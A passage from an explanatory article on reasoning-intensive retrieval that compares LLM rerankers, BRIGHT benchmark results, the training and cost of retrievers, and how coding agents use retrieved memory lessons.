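| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 20–35% | 41–44% | 43–59% |
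| GLM-5.2 | 10–12% | 11–18% | 69–76% |

All three rerankers improved the results in every test, whereas the crude reranker had made them worse in mathematics. But their order changed from test to test. GLM came last on easy mathematics and first on household tasks, so a developer can't safely rely on results from one kind of task to choose a reranker for another.

### Why the rerankers' scores differ so much

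Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. The instructions asked for a candidate that uses the same method as the problem. Each problem has three such equivalents, but only one counts as correct at each level. A reranker that picks the easy version is therefore marked right at the easy level and wrong at the hard level, even though that version uses the same method.

Haiku's results fit this explanation. With the Gemini embedding model's candidates, it picked the easy version for about 62% of queries and the hard version for 3%, so it put one of the two first for roughly 65% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the embedding model alone. Its low score at the hard level is therefore weak evidence that it fails to recognise a shared method.

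Letting the Gemini reranker reason step by step roughly doubled its gains at the easy level but halved them at the hard level. Rashid and Kellis noticed that the reranker sometimes chose a candidate for being a direct restatement of the query. They suspect that extra reasoning makes it favour the most recognisable version. Choosing that version would be sensible for someone who just wants a usable precedent.

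The household results may also understate how useful the rerankers are. Between 72% and 88% of their misses had the right type of task but the same object as the query, and an agent could probably use those records. However, the rerankers were told which relations to look for, because their instructions listed the task types, such as heating an object and then placing it, that the researchers used to decide which matches were correct. A pantry organiser with a long queue may not realise that the key constraint is the counter's fixed capacity, so a reranker would have to infer this from the records.

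Some of the gains in mathematics may come from remembering published problems. At the hard level, when the Gemini reranker sorted the Gemini embedding model's candidates, its gain was 19.8 points larger for the 57 queries from famous competitions than for the other 443. For the other five combinations of reranker and embedding model, the gain was also larger for the famous problems, but only by 1 to 8 points, which could be chance. Famous problems may also be easier to match for other reasons. The written reasoning did include some genuine analysis, such as recognising that a solution depends on remainders after division by 9.

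### What the first search leaves out

A reranker can't recover a case that the first search left out. The structural matcher in MAC/FAC has the same limit. At the hard level, the Qwen embedding model placed the hard equivalent in its top ten for only 21.0% of queries, so even a perfect reranker could not raise Hit@1 above 21.0%. The Gemini reranker brought Hit@1 to only 8.6%, which is 41.0% of that maximum.

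A longer list of candidates would contain the right case more often, but would also give the reranker more text to process. The expense is small for occasional searches. The whole study cost $17.24 for 4,338 recorded model calls, about 0.4 cents per call.

### A test for searches that need reasoning

The other approach is to improve the first search. Researchers usually measure progress on BRIGHT, a collection of 1,384 queries in 12 sets that came out in 2025. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, describe its three groups:

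- **StackExchange (seven sets).** These are questions from a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as biology and economics. The relevant texts are passages from web pages that good answers link to.
- **Coding (two sets).** LeetCode looks for solved programming problems that use the same algorithm, and Pony looks for documentation of a little-used programming language.
- **Theorems (three sets).** AoPS, which consists of competition problems, and TheoremQA Questions look for solved problems that use the same theorem or technique. TheoremQA Theorems looks for the theorem itself.

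LeetCode, AoPS and TheoremQA Questions come closest to a search for distant analogues. The StackExchange sets need a different kind of inference. In one, someone asks why trees grow normal stems again after being cut into logs. The relevant passage explains the answer by describing meristem, the plant tissue whose cells keep dividing, rather than a similar case.

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for single retrievers and for full pipelines, which add other steps. The scores are nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the 12 sets.

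| System | What it uses | BRIGHT average |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonIR-8B | One retriever | 24.4 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | One retriever | 28.9 |
| ReasonEmbed-8B | One retriever | 38.1 |
| ReasonRank-32B | Query rewriting, a retriever and a reranker | 38.0 |
| DIVER | Query expansion, a retriever and a reranker | 46.8 |
| INF-X-Retriever | Query rewriting and a retriever | 63.4 |

Keyword search scores 14.5. Two retrievers from October 2026 score between DIVER's retriever and ReasonEmbed. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports a score of 34.7 for a retriever that can write out reasoning about a query before it searches. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score from 18.7 to 30.5 with further training.

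INF-X-Retriever, the pipeline with the highest score in the table, doesn't use a compute-heavy reranker. It rewrites the query to state what the user needs, then searches with the new version. People who search their memory with a schema also change the query and leave the stored cases as they are.

### Competition mathematics lags behind

The averages hide large differences between the sets. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) ran 14 retrievers on all of BRIGHT. The table combines their results for keyword search and DIVER's retriever with Liu and colleagues' results for the Qwen model before and after training.

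| Queries | Keyword search | DIVER's retriever | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (average of seven sets) | 17.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 38.4 |
| Pony | 7.9 | 13.4 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
| LeetCode | 24.4 | 37.4 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| AoPS | 6.2 | 10.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| TheoremQA Questions | 10.4 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| TheoremQA Theorems | 4.9 | 37.1 | 40.9 | 46.9 |

Training nearly doubled the Qwen model's score on StackExchange, but its average fell from 14.8 to 12.7 on the three sets where the task is to find solved problems (LeetCode, AoPS and TheoremQA Questions). A model can therefore improve a lot on BRIGHT without getting better at finding problems that share a method.

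DIVER's retriever, which also has 4 billion parameters and comes from the same model family, did much better on LeetCode and TheoremQA Questions. Training can evidently help with such searches, perhaps when the training data include enough similar problems. But DIVER's retriever scored only 10.6 on AoPS. GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose model, had the best AoPS score of the 14 retrievers, at 15.1.

The scores on AoPS may be low because the method is harder to infer from a competition problem, which seldom names the theorem it needs. Incomplete labels could also lower the scores. BRIGHT marks an average of 4.7 documents as relevant to each AoPS problem, and a retriever gets no credit for finding a suitable problem that nobody has marked. The size of the store doesn't explain the low scores, because searches for AoPS and TheoremQA Questions cover the same number of documents, about 188,000.

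*SmallReason-ColBERT* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) reports that training a small retriever on reasoning queries raised its BRIGHT average from 18.2 to 19.6 but halved its AoPS score, from 9.8 to 4.9. The retriever keeps one vector per token. When the researchers added a component that weights each query token separately, the AoPS score recovered to 10.3 and the LeetCode score rose from 17.4 to 30.0. The rest of the model stayed the same, so its vectors must already have held useful information that equal weighting had obscured.

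Adding a language model's reasoning to the query helps on most of BRIGHT. With GPT-4's reasoning, the average score over the 14 retrievers rose from 18.6 to 24.7. But on AoPS and LeetCode, reasoning from each of five language models lowered scores by about 2 to 4 points. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* attributes this drop to the extra text, which dilutes an already precise problem statement. GPT-4's version of an AoPS query averaged 911 tokens, compared with 117 for the original. The five models are old, and a current model that can solve the problem might be able to name the method in a few words.

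### How developers train these retrievers

Developers of reasoning-trained retrievers mostly keep the usual contrastive loss and change the training examples. The text marked correct for a query should help answer it but need not resemble it. In the pantry example, the theatre record would be marked correct and the paperwork record would be a hard negative.

Zhao and colleagues used language models to generate such examples:

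1. Rewrite a short web search query as a longer question with some background.
2. Write a full answer and divide its reasoning into two or three parts.
3. Write a passage that supports each part.
4. Write an equal number of passages that share the topic but leave out the information the answer needs.

They produced 140,000 sets of examples, including simpler ones for questions that ask for a single fact. A version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B trained on a subset of them scored 27.7 on BRIGHT. But the passages are evidence for an answer, so they would rarely teach a model to match a pantry with a theatre. This may be one reason gains on StackExchange don't always carry over to solved problems.

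Liu and colleagues also used a new training method, which made small random changes to the embeddings and rewarded those that produced better rankings. Ordinary contrastive training on the same 4,963 queries raised the Qwen model to 30.1, compared with 30.5 for the new method, so for this model the training examples mattered far more than the method.

### What they cost

A reasoning-trained retriever can answer queries quickly, even if it takes hours to prepare the documents. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports that DIVER's retriever took about six hours to embed BRIGHT's 1.3 million documents on a machine with four H100 graphics processors (GPUs). A small embedding model took 34 minutes, and keyword search took less than four minutes to build its index. Once the documents were ready, DIVER's retriever took 28 milliseconds per query, compared with 12 for the small model and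 62 for keyword search.

It was also much faster than general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters, which took more than 200 milliseconds. That comparison may be unfair, because the memory figures suggest that the larger models were split across the four GPUs, which would slow them down, while the reasoning-trained models were not.

Reranking takes far more computation. Wei and colleagues estimate that ReasonRank-32B needs about 1,000 times as much as ReasonEmbed-8B. The two score almost the same on BRIGHT, but ReasonRank reranked candidates from ReasonIR, a weaker retriever, so its score partly reflects what ReasonIR found.

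Reasoning training doesn't remove the dependence on wording either. In the cost study, replacing up to three words per query with synonyms lowered ReasonIR's score from 24.1 to 18.7. The score of the general-purpose GTE-Qwen2 rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.5. Some of the automatically chosen synonyms may have changed a query's meaning, but both models received the same kinds of change.

A system could save computation by calling a reranker only when the first search seems to have failed, but the similarity score is a poor guide to whether it has. For DIVER's retriever, a successful query had a higher top score than a failed one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

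### Coding agents did better with plain search

More careful selection can also make an agent's results worse. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5-mini coding agent lessons from other kinds of programming task. The lessons were short and general, with no file names or other details of the original task. The agent wrote a brief plan for each new task, and an embedding model retrieved the three lessons closest to the plan.

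The researchers compared this with two more elaborate methods. In one, GPT-5-mini chose the three most helpful lessons from the 20 closest. In the other, it rewrote the retrieved lessons to suit the task. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Method | Programming contests | Software repairs | Scientific code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 91.0% | 73.0% | 11.1% | 58.4% |
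| Reranking | 92.0% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 59.8% |
| Rewriting | 92.0% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 60.8% |
| Embedding search alone | 93.0% | 77.0% | 18.9% | 63.0% |

Plain embedding search was best on all three sets, though reranking and rewriting were still better than no memory. The differences are small. The percentages imply 100 tasks in each of the first two sets and 90 in the third, so embedding search solved only nine more of the 290 tasks than reranking did, which could be chance.

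Kim and colleagues suggest that reranking and rewriting did worse because it is hard to foresee at the start what an agent will need over many steps. This is plausible because most of the lessons that helped were about how to work, such as checking the required output format or testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from strategies for particular algorithms. In one software repair task, the agent failed without memory but succeeded after it retrieved a lesson from a programming contest that advised writing a quick test. A model that reads only the task description may not predict that such a test will be useful.

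But this explanation is incomplete, because embedding search also chose its lessons at the start. If the agent's needs were hard to foresee, that could explain why reranking didn't help, but not why it did worse than embedding search. Perhaps GPT-5-mini preferred lessons about the task's subject and passed over general advice that would have been more useful. The researchers could test their explanation by retrieving new lessons at each step and comparing the same methods again.

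The result is also consistent with Rashid and Kellis's. Their rerankers checked for a specific relation, a shared method or procedure, while GPT-5-mini picked whatever seemed most helpful. The coding lessons also left out most surface details already, so a reranker had less to correct. Surface matches still caused some of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined in tasks that the agent solved only without memory. Lessons that looked similar but had an irrelevant structure led the agent to make wrong assumptions.

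### Searching more than once

An agent can make up for a weak first search by searching again once it knows more. Zhao and colleagues tested this with BRIGHT-Pro, their extension of BRIGHT's StackExchange sets. Experts divided each of 739 questions into the parts that a good answer should cover and found passages for each part. Retrievers score higher when they cover different parts of the answer. In a single search, keyword search scored 40.3 and ranked twelfth of 13 retrievers, while the best, BGE-Reasoner-8B, scored 68.0.

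The gap almost disappeared on a sample of 175 questions when GPT-5-mini could search without a limit. With keyword search, its answers averaged 4.42 out of 5 for quality after an average of 5.7 searches. With BGE-Reasoner, they averaged 4.43 after 5.1 searches. The agent's later queries contained more specific terms that keyword search could match.

These questions ask for evidence, and BRIGHT-Pro leaves out the coding and theorem sets, so the result may not extend to distant analogues. More searches don't help if they keep returning the same kind of text. In one run, 12 searches returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. The agent reworded its query many times but never found evidence for the two most important parts of the answer.
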